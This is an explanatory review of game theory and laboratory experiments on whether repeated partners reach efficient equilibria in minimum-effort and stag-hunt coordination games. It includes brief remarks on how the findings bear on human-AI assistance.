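# Do People Converge to Good Equilibria When They Coordinate Repeatedly with a Partner?

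## What a good equilibrium is and what it means to converge to one

People who work together repeatedly tend to settle into routines, and a routine can last even when everyone in it would be better off with a different one. Suppose two colleagues write a report together every month, and each rushes their half. Both would prefer a report with two careful halves, but if only one of them is careful, the report improves too little to justify the extra effort, so both keep rushing.

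A person and an AI assistant can get into the same position. The person writes one-line instructions because the assistant has only ever made small, cautious edits, and the assistant makes such edits because one-line instructions don't give it enough detail to do anything bolder. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues on theoretical grounds that people do settle for such routines, carrying on as long as enough of the output is good enough and changing strategy only when errors wear down their trust.

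Game theory studies situations like these, in which a person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, an army of brave soldiers flees the field although each of them would have preferred that all stand and fight. The soldiers have only one battle, but colleagues with another report to write next month can try again. It is natural to hope that with enough repetitions two partners will reach the better arrangement. Economists have tested this in the laboratory since around 1990.

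The answer matters to AI researchers because some theories of AI assistance assume that the human learns too. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a human and an assistant can learn to work well together over many rounds when they share a goal that only the human can observe. But the proof assumes that each follows a particular learning algorithm, and real people may not learn the way the human's algorithm does.

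### Better and worse equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the other's action, so there are several equilibria. For example, two drivers approaching each other pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and once everyone keeps left, no driver gains by keeping right.

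Drivers only need to agree on a side of the road, because left and right are equally good. Coordination is harder in games where some equilibria are better than others. Here, a "good" equilibrium means an efficient one, which gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. Economists also call it payoff dominant. A Nash equilibrium need not be efficient. It requires only that no player would want to change their action alone, so two hasty colleagues can be in equilibrium just as two careful ones can.

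In a coordination game, a player who is sure that the partner will do their part in the efficient equilibrium wants to do the same out of self-interest, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each player gains by not cooperating. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, observes that coordination games therefore lack the usual incentive problem, yet people still find them difficult to play. The difficulty comes from doubt about what the partner will do, and two standard games show how much doubt is enough to cause it.

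### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, gave economists the first of these. Each player privately picks an effort from 1 to 7. The lowest effort that anyone picks sets the benefit for everybody, and each player pays for their own effort:

payoff = $0.60 + $0.20 × lowest effort − $0.10 × own effort

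Crawford reads it as a model of a team whose slowest member is a bottleneck, so if one person shirks, the others' extra work is wasted. For this reason economists also call it the weak-link game. The rule gives these payoffs in dollars to a player who chooses 1, 4 or 7. Blanks mark combinations that can't occur, because the lowest effort can't exceed the player's own.

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 1 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 7 |
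|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | | |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.30 |

If two partners both choose 7, each earns 0.60 + 1.40 − 0.70 = $1.30. If both choose 1, each earns 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.10 = $0.70. Both outcomes are equilibria, as is every other outcome in which the partners choose the same effort. If one partner then raises their effort by a step, they pay 10 cents more and gain nothing, because the other's effort is now the minimum. If they lower it by a step, they save 10 cents but also lower the minimum effort, which costs them 20 cents. Either change leaves them 10 cents worse off, and bigger changes lose more. The game therefore has seven equilibria in which players do not randomise, one for each effort level. Each player earns between $0.70 and $1.30 in these equilibria, and all players rank them the same way.

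A player might choose less than 7 because effort 7 earns only 10 cents if the partner chooses 1, whereas effort 1 earns 70 cents whatever the partner does. If the partner is equally likely to choose 7 or 1, effort 7 earns either $1.30 or $0.10, which averages to the same $0.70. For a player who expects one of those two choices, effort 7 is therefore worth choosing if the partner is more likely than not to choose it too.

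That requires only modest trust between two people. A group of sixteen requires far more, because a single low choice spoils the result for everyone. The chance that all fifteen others choose 7 must now exceed one half, so if they choose independently, each must be more than 95% likely to choose 7. Van Huyck and his colleagues ran the game with the same payoff table in groups of 14 to 16 and in pairs, and the two versions are very different tests of whether people can coordinate.

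### The stag hunt and its basin of attraction

The other standard game is older. In 1755 Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them do their part, while any one of them can catch a rabbit or a hare alone. In the modern stag hunt two players each choose between a risky action (stag), which pays most if both choose it, and a safe action (hare), which pays less. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of laboratory coordination games, take as their paradigm the payoffs that Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) used in *Communication in Coordination Games*:

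| Own choice | Partner chooses risky | Partner chooses safe |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1,000 | 0 |
| Safe | 800 | 800 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to choose risky, since a player who switched to safe would get 800 instead of 1,000. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose safe, since a player who switched to risky would get 0 instead of 800.

Let *p* be the probability that the partner chooses risky. The risky action then earns 1,000 × *p* on average, and the safe action earns 800 for certain. Risky is the better choice only if *p* is more than 80%, and at exactly 80% the two actions tie. Risky, the efficient action, is therefore still a best response as long as the probability that the partner plays safe is at most 20%. Game theorists call this maximum, 0.2, the size of the risky action's basin of attraction.

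*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) sets out a general formula that gives the same number. A player who plays safe against a partner who plays risky gives up 1,000 − 800 = 200. A player who plays risky against a partner who plays safe gives up 800 − 0 = 800. The basin is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, or 200 / 1,000 = 0.2.

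They illustrate what the basin measures with two stag hunts that differ only in the payoff for choosing stag alone, which is −1 in one game and −100 in the other. In both games, each player earns 1 if both choose stag and 0 if both choose hare, and a player who chooses hare against stag earns −1. The equilibria and their payoffs are the same in both games, but the formula gives a basin of two thirds in the first and about 0.02 in the second. Few people would choose stag in the second game with a partner they knew nothing about.

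Risk dominance turns this idea into a rule for picking an action. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk dominant action is the best choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either one. In the game with payoffs of 1,000 and 800, such a player expects 500 from risky and 800 from safe, so safe is risk dominant. Equivalently, the efficient action is risk dominant only when its basin is larger than one half. Payoff dominance and risk dominance therefore select different actions in this game, which is why experimenters like it. The efficient choice is less risky in the minimum-effort game for pairs. If 7 and 1 were the only choices there, they would have the same expected payoff at even odds. A pair could therefore reach the efficient equilibrium in the minimum-effort game but fail to reach it in this stag hunt, without any inconsistency.

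The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed both criteria as rules for predicting which equilibrium players would choose. Jagau (2024) found in *To Catch a Stag* that each criterion has its own effect on people's choices. He also remarked that after five decades of such work, economists still cannot predict how real-life coordination will turn out, even in simple cases.

### Strategic uncertainty

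Strategic uncertainty means not knowing what the partner will do, even when both players know the rules and payoffs perfectly. The partner's choice depends on their guess about you, which in turn depends on what they think you will guess about them. The arithmetic is the same as for a lottery ticket that pays 1,000 with some probability and otherwise nothing, but a lottery has stated odds, or at least odds that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the buyer. According to Crawford, a player who chooses 7 in the minimum-effort game must think that 7 is obviously the right choice, and obvious enough for the others to count on everybody seeing it.

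Choosing the safe option also doesn't necessarily mean that someone dislikes risk in general. A person who would accept a gamble with an 80% chance of winning may still refuse to bet on a stranger's confidence in them. *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) separates attitudes toward known odds from attitudes toward uncertainty about another person's choice. Participants were asked what sure payment they would accept in place of playing a stag hunt, and then what they would accept in place of lotteries with the same possible payoffs.

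### The same partner or a new one

Players can repeat a game with the same partner in every round, which is called fixed matching, or with a partner drawn at random from the group each round, which is called random matching. Some experimenters instead rotate partners so that everyone meets everyone else a set number of times. Cooper and colleagues, for example, had each subject play every other subject twice.

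A player with changing partners learns what people in the room generally do, while a player with a fixed partner learns what that person does and can also influence it, since the partner sees the result of one round before choosing in the next. Suppose both partners are at effort 1 in the minimum-effort game and one of them jumps to 7. That player earns 60 cents less than before in each round the partner stays at 1 and 60 cents more in each round after the partner follows, so one round of efficient play makes up for one round of waiting. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 1,000 and 800, a lone risky choice costs 800 and a round of joint success gains only 200, so each round of waiting takes four good rounds to recover. The jump is much harder to justify under random matching, because somebody else will probably collect most of the benefit.

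In practice, random matching can resemble play with a long-term partner. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, whose data Dal Bó and colleagues reanalysed, matched people randomly, but each session had eight people and 75 rounds, so any two of them met about eleven times on average. Evidence from random matching bears indirectly on long-term partners, and how indirectly depends on the number of people in a session.

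### Settling, settling well and settling soon

Asking whether people "learn to coordinate" combines three questions: whether their play settles at all, whether it settles on the efficient equilibrium, and how many rounds that takes. The same pair can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Devetag and Ortmann note that researchers sometimes use "coordination failure" to mean that players reached no equilibrium and sometimes to mean that they reached one other than the best.

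Convergence, in the strict sense, means that play settles on one equilibrium and stays there. This isn't guaranteed, even when both partners are trying to adapt to each other. Suppose one player in a stag hunt starts with risky and the other with safe, and each then copies the other's last move. They swap choices every round and never match. Each earns 0 and 800 in alternate rounds, an average of 400, which is half of what each would earn if both always played safe. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about people who work with machines. In its test, a cooking game, a human and an AI have to agree without talking on one of three recipes, each of which needs an ingredient from both of them. If both keep adjusting to each other, they may drift between recipes and never settle on one.

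Partners can converge to an inefficient equilibrium. Two partners who choose effort 1 in every round have converged completely, since each predicts the other perfectly and has no reason to change, but they earn little more than half of what they could. A pair at the inefficient equilibrium of the stag hunt earns 800 out of a possible 1,000, so the size of the loss differs considerably between games.

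If a study reports only the share of risky choices in a stag hunt, readers may not be able to tell whether pairs converged to an equilibrium. When half of all choices are risky, half the pairs may have reached the efficient equilibrium and the other half the safe one, for an average payoff of 900. The share would be the same if every pair had one risky and one safe player, but the average payoff would be 400.

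The
speed of convergence matters because partnerships end. Over ten rounds of the minimum-effort game, a pair that plays 7 from the start earns $13.00 each. A pair that spends six rounds at effort 1 and then moves to 7 earns $9.40 each, and a pair that stays at 1 earns $7.00 each. The late pair does as well as the early one in the last round, but it has missed more than half of the possible gain. Fast convergence is not in itself a good sign, since the quickest way to settle is often for both players to give up on the risky action after one disappointment.

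## What theory predicts for two partners who play repeatedly

To predict where two partners will end up, some theorists ask which equilibrium sensible players would pick before the first round. Others assume a rule for how players adjust from round to round and work out where it leads.

### Choosing by reasoning alone

Harsanyi and Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, set out to choose a single equilibrium as the solution of every game. Where payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict, as in the stag hunt with payoffs of 1,000 and 800, they ranked payoff dominance first, so their solution is for both players to choose the risky action. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, note that Harsanyi and Selten knew the justification for this ranking was questionable.

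Defenders of payoff dominance often argue, following the economist Thomas Schelling, that players who could talk would agree on the efficient equilibrium, and that since both know this, they don't need to talk. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this nearly amounts to assuming that the pair reasons as one person, when each player chooses alone. They describe a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. It is efficient for both to accept, but accepting pays on average only if the stranger is more than 90% likely to accept. Van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

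They derive risk dominance instead, from small doubts about the payoffs. In a stag hunt scaled so that joint risky play pays 1, a lone risky choice pays 0 and the safe action pays *x*, suppose each player sees *x* with a slight error. A player whose estimate is above 1 plays safe whatever the partner does. A player whose estimate is just below 1 knows that the partner may well have seen a number above 1, so this player also plays safe. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower estimates, and so on down. Similar reasoning starts from estimates below 0, where the risky action is always better, and works upward. The two lines of reasoning meet at one half. A player with that estimate thinks the partner is equally likely to have seen a higher number and play safe or a lower one and play risky, so the risky action pays one half on average, the same as the safe one. Players therefore choose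 safe whenever *x* is above one half, however small the errors are. In the 1,000/800 game *x* is 0.8, so the prediction is safe play.

This depends on what the players are unsure about. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each have a small, independent chance of meeting an unusually valuable hare. When *x* is otherwise 0.8, two hunters can still both hunt the stag in equilibrium if that chance is at most 20%.

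For pairs, the theories based on risk agree. Van Damme and Carlsson compare their own rule with Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance and two rules from the work of the economist Werner Güth, and all four switch to the safe action at *x* = 1/2. With three hunters who must all cooperate, the switching point is 1/3 for their own rule, 0.38 for risk dominance, and 1/2 and 1/4 for the two rules from Güth's work. So for two players, the dispute is between theories based on risk and theories based on payoff. It concerns a game played once, and none of these rules takes account of what happened in earlier rounds.

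### Best responses lock in the first rounds

In the simplest theory of adjustment, players look at the last round and move toward the choice that would have been best in it. Suppose two players in the minimum-effort game start at 7 and 4, and each learns only the lower of the two efforts. The player at 7 moves down toward 4. The player at 4 has no evidence that the partner chose anything higher, and stays at 4. Once both are at 4, neither has a reason to change. If they had started at 7 and 2, they would have ended at 2.

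*Behavioral Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Crawford, 2013), gives a general version of this result. If players differ in their first guesses but afterwards adjust in the same way, without error, they settle on the value that the early rounds produced, regardless of how many players there are. A population that plays the 1,000/800 stag hunt with random partners behaves similarly. If 85% of people start with risky, risky is the best response and everyone moves to it, but if 75% do, everyone moves to safe. Theory of this kind can explain why a bad routine lasts, but predicting whether a new pair will fall into one requires information about how people choose in round one.

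It also can't explain any movement after the first rounds. Crawford points out that in most of the large-group experiments the lowest effort began above 1 and then fell to 1. Error-free adjustment rules this out, so models of adjustment need some noise.

### Rare mistakes and the very long run

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, added rare mistakes to best-response adjustment. A population then never settles permanently, because enough simultaneous mistakes can always move it from one equilibrium to another. But some equilibria are easier to leave than others. If 100 people play the 1,000/800 stag hunt, about 20 must err at once to move the population from risky to safe, but about 80 must do so to move it back. As mistakes become rarer, the move back to risky becomes far less likely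 than the move to safe, and the population spends almost all its time at the safe equilibrium. In symmetric two-action games like this one, the population almost always plays the risk dominant action in the long run, even when it is inefficient.

Reaching that long run takes a very long time. Even if each of the 100 people errs 5% of the time, 20 or more err together only about once in ten million rounds, and that is the easier of the two transitions. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that in large populations where anyone may meet anyone, history largely determines play over any finite horizon. In its review of this work, *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) notes that the wait can be shorter if the population can move through a series of neighbouring states. It also mentions a more basic objection from James Bergin and Barton Lipman, who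 showed that any stable state can be the one that survives if the mistake rates are suitably chosen. For example, if people err less when things are going well, the efficient equilibrium may be the harder one to leave.

Two partners are a very small population, so mistakes can matter sooner. But if each partner responds only to the other's last move, the argument from counting mistakes no longer gives either equilibrium an advantage, whatever the payoffs. One mistake is enough to break up either equilibrium. One partner then plays risky while the other plays safe, and they switch actions every round until a second mistake leaves them both playing risky or both playing safe, with equal probability.

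The safe action regains its advantage if the partners have longer memories. Suppose each responds to the partner's last ten moves. Risky is then worth playing only if at least nine of the ten were risky (at eight the two actions tie). Three mistakes in ten rounds by someone who intends to play risky are enough to make the partner switch to safe, while someone who intends to play safe would have to make nine mistakes to make the partner switch to risky. With a 5% mistake rate, the chance of at least three mistakes in a given ten rounds is about 1%, and the chance of at least nine is about 2 in 100 billion. Over a hundred rounds, such a pair might leave the efficient equilibrium by accident but would almost certainly not reach it that way.

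Even this may overstate how much mistakes matter later on. The long-run models hold the mistake rate constant, but Crawford argues that players' beliefs grow more alike as they watch the same results, so the noise fades and play stays wherever it has drifted by then.

### Potential in the minimum-effort game

Risk dominance compares two equilibria, and the minimum-effort game has seven. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, extend the idea with a function called the potential. Dividing the payoffs in the original game by 20 cents and dropping the constant leaves

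payoff = lowest effort − *c* × own effort

where *c*, the cost of a unit of effort, is 1/2. The potential counts the shared benefit once and subtracts everybody's costs:

*V* = lowest effort − *c* × sum of efforts

When one player alone changes effort, *V* changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff, because the others' costs stay the same. The combination of efforts with the highest *V* is therefore an equilibrium, and Goeree and Holt use it as their prediction. If all *n* players choose the same effort *e*, then *V* = *e* − *nce* = *e*(1 − *nc*), which rises with effort if *nc* is below 1 and falls if it is above 1.

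For two players with *c* = 1/2, *nc* is 1 and *V* is zero at every common effort from 1 to 7, so potential doesn't distinguish between the equilibria. For fifteen players, *nc* is 7.5 and *V* is −6.5*e*, so potential is much higher when everyone chooses 1 (−6.5) than when everyone chooses 7 (−45.5). The two versions of the original experiment therefore tested a tie and an extreme case, and neither could show what happens when *nc* is slightly above or below 1.

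Changing the price of effort would break the tie. If effort cost 5 cents a unit instead of 10, *c* would be 1/4 and potential would select effort 7 for a pair. At 15 cents, *c* would be 3/4 and potential would select effort 1. Best-response theories don't capture this difference, because matching the partner's effort is the best response at all three prices. The price does change the loss from a mismatch, since choosing one step above the partner wastes *c* and choosing one step below forfeits 1 − *c*. Goeree and Holt's randomly matched pairs did choose higher efforts when effort cost less.

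### Adding noise to the equilibrium itself

People don't always pick their best response, and they are more likely to miss it when missing it costs little. The logit equilibrium builds this into the definition of equilibrium. With a fixed list of possible efforts, each player's choice follows the rule

probability of effort *e* = exp(*U*(*e*) / *μ*) ÷ the sum of exp(*U*(*k*) / *μ*) over every possible effort *k*

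Here *U*(*e*) is the expected payoff of effort *e*, and *μ* measures the noise. A very large *μ* makes every effort equally likely, and as *μ* approaches zero the player nearly always chooses the best one. The expected payoffs depend on the partner's likely effort, and the partner follows the same rule. In a logit equilibrium, each player responds noisily to the other's actual choice probabilities.

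*Minimum-effort coordination games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2001) proves that the minimum-effort game has only one logit equilibrium if players can choose any effort in a range. For a pair with *c* = 1/2, Goeree and Holt's equation for this equilibrium implies that efforts are distributed symmetrically around the middle of the range, so on a scale from 1 to 7 they should cluster around 4. Adding noise therefore gives a prediction in a case where the equilibria tie on potential, and the predicted outcome is mediocre, between the best and worst equilibria.

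In the stag hunt with payoffs of 1,000 and 800 and *μ* = 40, the rule has one equilibrium in which players choose risky about 99% of the time and another in which they almost never do. With *μ* = 200, only one equilibrium remains, and players choose risky about 2% of the time. The efficient equilibrium disappears because risky has the higher expected payoff only when the partner is more than 80% likely to choose it too, and players this noisy don't choose it that reliably.

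*Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2004) models how players might reach such an equilibrium. Each player keeps shifting toward choices with higher expected payoffs, with random errors along the way. In a broad class of games that includes the minimum-effort game and the stag hunt, this process converges to a logit equilibrium. Where there are several, the starting point determines which one players reach, so history matters here too. Players in the model respond to the overall distribution of choices, which suits random matching, but they don't consider how their current choice might affect a particular partner's later choices.

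### What a fixed partner changes

With a fixed partner, a player can deliberately take a loss to move the pair to a better equilibrium. In the 1,000/800 stag hunt, a player who makes the risky choice alone loses 800 compared with playing safe, and four rounds of joint success, which gain 200 each, make up for it. Over ten rounds, a leader who plays risky from the start and whose partner joins from round two earns 9,000, compared with 8,000 if both had always played safe.

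The partner may not follow, and the leader has to play risky a second time before finding out. Suppose the partner follows in the second round with probability *q* and otherwise never does, and the leader gives up after two failures. With *m* rounds left after the first, the expected gain from leading is

−800 + *q* × 200*m* − (1 − *q*) × 800

which is positive if *q* is greater than 8 / (*m* + 4). In the minimum-effort game a jump from effort 1 to effort 7 risks 60 cents a round to gain 60 cents a round, and the same calculation gives 2 / (*m* + 1). The table shows how likely the partner must be to follow before leading pays.

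| Length of partnership | Stag hunt (1,000/800) | Minimum-effort game (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 62% | 20% |
| 20 rounds | 35% | 10% |
| 100 rounds | 8% | 2% |

These thresholds are easy to meet in a long partnership. A leader could also keep making the risky choice until the partner follows. If the partner has a one-in-four chance of following after each risky choice, this leader loses 3,200 over four rounds on average. Recovering that loss takes sixteen good rounds, so the plan is poor for a partnership of ten rounds but good for one of a hundred.

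Each partner would still rather the other went first. In the ten-round example, the follower earns 800 in the first round and 1,000 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9,800, which is 800 more than the leader earns. Two partners may therefore both wait even if they see the value of leading, and each round they wait leaves fewer rounds to make up the earnings lost by leading.

Repetition doesn't remove the bad equilibria either. If one partner will play safe in all ten rounds whatever happens, the other's best response is to play safe too, so ten rounds of joint safe play is an equilibrium of the repeated game. Crawford notes that any pattern in which players switch together from one equilibrium to another is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. The ten-round stag hunt has 1,024 such patterns, and the ten-round minimum-effort game has more than 280 million. In the prisoner's dilemma,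 repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium when it isn't one in a single round. In these coordination games, the efficient outcome is already an equilibrium in a single round, and repetition adds new ways to reach it but also a great many equilibria in which the players don't.

Which of these equilibria a pair reaches depends on what each partner expects the other to do after a first move that lowers the mover's immediate payoff. Crawford observes that experimental subjects with a fixed partner do make such moves, but he sees no obvious way to model this. Learning models describe people who improve at a game by playing it many times, but here the game is the whole partnership, which the subjects played only once.

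## Minimum-effort experiments: large groups fail, fixed pairs mostly succeed

If two players respond only to the last round, they end up at the lower of their two first-round choices. In the laboratory, most fixed pairs do better than that. Van Huyck and colleagues found the first evidence of this in the experiment that introduced the minimum-effort game, although economists remember that experiment mainly for how badly its large groups did.

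### Groups of 14 to 16 people

Each of the seven large groups had 14 to 16 undergraduates from Texas A&M University, who played together for ten rounds. They couldn't talk, and after each round the experimenters normally announced only the lowest effort anyone had chosen. In a few cases the experimenters announced every choice, which Crawford thinks made little difference.

First-round choices varied widely, but in a group of this size one very cautious person is enough to determine the result. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) reports that the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups from the fourth round on. Most people then lowered their effort too, and by the tenth round 72% of all participants had reached 1.

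To check whether the students had understood the payoff table, the experimenters had some of the same groups play five rounds in which effort cost nothing, so choosing 7 never earned less than choosing a lower number. In the first round 84% of people chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did, so they could evidently see which outcome was best. But even 96% doesn't guarantee an efficient result in a large group. If each of fifteen people has a 4% chance of choosing a lower number, nearly half of all groups will contain at least one who does.

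The experimenters then restored the cost of 10 cents a step, and choices collapsed again, faster than the first time. Within five rounds, 84% of people were choosing 1. The participants knew that 7 was best for all of them and had just seen nearly everyone in the same group choose it. But once a wrong guess about the others cost money again, too few would count on the others to choose 7.

Other experimenters have found the same decline many times. Devetag and Ortmann list replications with 6 to 14 players. Weber ran five groups of twelve people for twelve rounds, and none coordinated on an effort level above 1.

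Large groups don't always end up making low choices, though. In a related game, Van Huyck and his colleagues tied the benefit to the group's median choice, so that a single low choice couldn't greatly reduce everyone's payoff. Groups of nine nearly always settled on their first-round median within five or ten rounds. Devetag and Ortmann point out that the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the penalty for being far from the others was also steeper in the median game. Still, it suggests that large groups do so badly in the minimum-effort game because everyone depends on the least confident person, and a larger group is likely to contain a less confident one.

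### The same people in pairs

Some of the Texas students then played in pairs, with the same payoff table as before. After each round, the pairs learned only the lower of their two efforts. In some sessions people kept one partner for seven rounds, and in others they got a new partner every round. All of them had just seen effort in a large group fall to 1.

*Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency* (Camerer and Knez, 2000) reports that only one of 14 fixed pairs played the efficient equilibrium in the first round. By the seventh round, 12 did.

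So at least 11 pairs climbed to 7 from a worse start. They couldn't have done this by best-response adjustment alone, because someone in each pair had to choose a higher number than the last round justified. Crawford believes that people in the fixed pairs were partly trying to influence their partner's next choice, while people in the other versions of the experiment used past rounds only to predict what others would do.

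The choices of pairs who changed partners support this reading. They drifted from round to round with no clear trend. Potential theory doesn't favour any of the seven equilibria for pairs at this effort cost, so it would not have predicted a trend. Fixed and changing pairs had the same payoff table and came out of the same large groups. They differed in whether the person who saw your choice would still be your partner in the next round.

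The original result comes from only 14 pairs, however. If 12 of 14 succeed, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 57% to 98%.

Camerer and Knez ran another 23 fixed pairs, using students at the University of Chicago who had not played in a large group first. These pairs played only five rounds, and all but two were efficient by the end. They also started much better. In the first round 38 of the 46 students chose 7, so at least 15 of the 23 pairs were efficient immediately. In a separate session, all four pairs reached 7 by the fifth round.

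The Chicago pairs may have started better because they had no bad experience behind them, or because the experimenters recruited partly in economics classes. The students were also asked to guess their partner's choice in every round and earned 10 cents for each correct guess, which may have prompted them to consider the partner's view of the game. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Still, the Chicago pairs show that fresh partners often start at the efficient equilibrium, and the Texas pairs show that partners who start badly can usually reach it anyway.

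Niceness alone probably doesn't explain why fixed pairs succeed. Camerer and Knez also had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for five rounds with the same partner. It had the same seven numbered choices, but a lower number always earned more for the person who chose it. By the fifth round, most people were choosing 1 and only two were choosing 7. Keeping the same partner was not enough to produce cooperation when each player gained by letting the other down. In the minimum-effort game nobody gains that way, so a player only has to be convinced that the partner will also choose a high number.

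### From two people to three

Groups of three do much worse than pairs. In *Creating Expectational Assets in the Laboratory*, Knez and Camerer (1994) had 20 groups of three play for five rounds. Four groups reached the efficient equilibrium, and five ended with everyone choosing 1. Camerer and Knez later ran seven more groups of three, of which one reached 7 and two came close.

Weber pooled these results with those for pairs and larger groups, looking at the lowest effort in the fifth round.

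| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Combining the 14 pairs from Texas with the 23 from Chicago gives 37 pairs and narrows the confidence interval for the success rate to roughly 71% to 95%. The 37% figure for groups of three counts every group in which at least one person chose 1, even if the other members were still choosing higher numbers.

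Larger groups are less likely to start at the efficient equilibrium because every member has to choose 7. If everyone independently chose 7 as often as the Chicago pairs did in their first round, 68% of pairs would start there, compared with 56% of groups of three and 6% of groups of fifteen. The drop from 68% to 56% is too small to explain more than part of the fall from 86% to 18% between pairs and groups of three.

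People also choose more cautiously in groups of three than in pairs. In the seven later groups of three, 12 of 21 people (57%) started at 7, compared with 83% in the pairs. They had reason to be cautious, since choosing 7 over 1 requires being about 71% sure that each of two partners will choose 7, compared with 50% for a single partner.

The groups then moved in opposite directions. Over five rounds, the number of people choosing an effort of 7 in those groups of three fell from twelve to seven, and the number choosing 1 rose from one to six. Someone who keeps choosing a high effort needs only one other person to raise their effort in a pair, but two in a group of three. If only one of those two does, the lowest effort stays where it was and both people who tried lose money.

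As Goeree and Holt summarise it, Knez and Camerer's explanation is that two players only have to think about what each believes about the other, whereas with a third player, everyone must also consider what the other two believe about each other. The pairs and the groups of three took part in different sessions, so differences between the participants could explain some of the gap. But when Knez and Camerer merged small groups into larger ones partway through, coordination got worse every time.

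### The price of effort

In all of these groups, effort cost half as much as the benefit it could bring. Goeree and Holt varied this cost to see whether it changed the effort levels people ended up choosing. They recruited 60 students at the University of Virginia for six sessions of ten people, who played ten rounds with randomly drawn partners. Each person chose an effort level from 110 to 170, fractions included, and earned the lower of the two choices in cents, minus a cost for each unit of their own effort. That cost was a quarter of a cent in three sessions and three quarters of a cent in the other three. After each round, people saw their partner's choice.

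The price had no detectable effect in the first round. Average effort in both treatments was near 140, the middle of the range, and the choices were so scattered that Goeree and Holt could not statistically distinguish them from random numbers. By the fifth round, efforts in the two treatments clearly differed. The table gives average efforts over rounds 8 to 10.

| Cost of a unit of effort | Session averages | Overall average |
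|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 151, 166, 159 | 159 |
| 3/4 | 131, 112, 135 | 126 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, these overall averages are about 5.9 and 2.6. People therefore learned within a few rounds to respond to the cost of effort, which best-response theories can't explain.

However, most sessions had not converged to an equilibrium. Individual choices in the last three rounds were spread out, with a standard deviation of 11 in the low-cost treatment and 14 in the high-cost one. Goeree and Holt ran two further sessions of 20 rounds to see whether the averages would reach the ends of the range, but the averages stopped changing after six or seven rounds.

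This is roughly what the logit equilibrium predicts, with noisy players spread around an average that depends on the cost of effort. Goeree and Holt estimated the amount of noise from the last three rounds and got predicted averages of 154 and 126. Since they fitted the noise to the same choices, a close match is not very surprising. They then used the same estimate for a harder test, predicting the choices of randomly matched groups of three. The prediction was 129 for a cost of 1/2, and the group finished close to that. The prediction was 154 for a cost of 1/10, but after the seventh round the noise disappeared and everyone stayed at or near the maximum of 170, which was better than predicted.

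Groups of three can also reach the highest effort level, even with changing partners, if the cost of effort is low enough. The success of fixed pairs in Texas and Chicago may likewise depend on the moderate cost of effort in those experiments.

Goeree and Holt's pairs changed partners every round, so their results don't show how a fixed pair would behave when effort is costly. But we can calculate the incentives to lead. Suppose two partners are both at 110 and one jumps to 170. At a cost of 1/4, the leader loses 15 cents for each round spent waiting and gains 45 cents for each round after the partner follows. At a cost of 3/4, the leader loses 45 cents and gains 15, so each round of waiting takes three good rounds to recover. Having a fixed partner makes leading possible at either cost, but at the higher one a player has to be much more patient or much more confident in the partner.

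### More rounds and smaller steps

Ten rounds may be too few for a group to recover from a bad start. Berninghaus and Ehrhart (1998), in *Time horizon and equilibrium selection in tacit coordination games*, tested this with fixed groups of eight people who played 10, 30 or 90 rounds, with payoffs scaled so that the total at stake was the same. One of six groups reached the efficient equilibrium with 10 rounds, three of six with 30 and five of six with 90. This suggests that even groups of eight will correct a bad equilibrium if they have enough time.

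The same effect did not appear in a larger experiment. In *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023) had 78 fixed groups of four people in Copenhagen play either 10 or 50 rounds. Three of the 38 groups that played 10 rounds reached the efficient equilibrium, as did four of the 40 groups that played 50. Only two of the 50-round groups reached it after starting lower.

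Participants in the two experiments began similarly but reacted differently to the first results. In Berninghaus and Ehrhart's groups, people who had chosen the lowest effort raised it in the next round 48% of the time in 10-round games, and more than 60% of the time in 30- and 90-round games. In Copenhagen, they did so between 8% and 24% of the time, depending on the treatment. People there who had chosen more than the minimum usually lowered their effort, and few participants said afterwards that they had tried to get the others to raise theirs.

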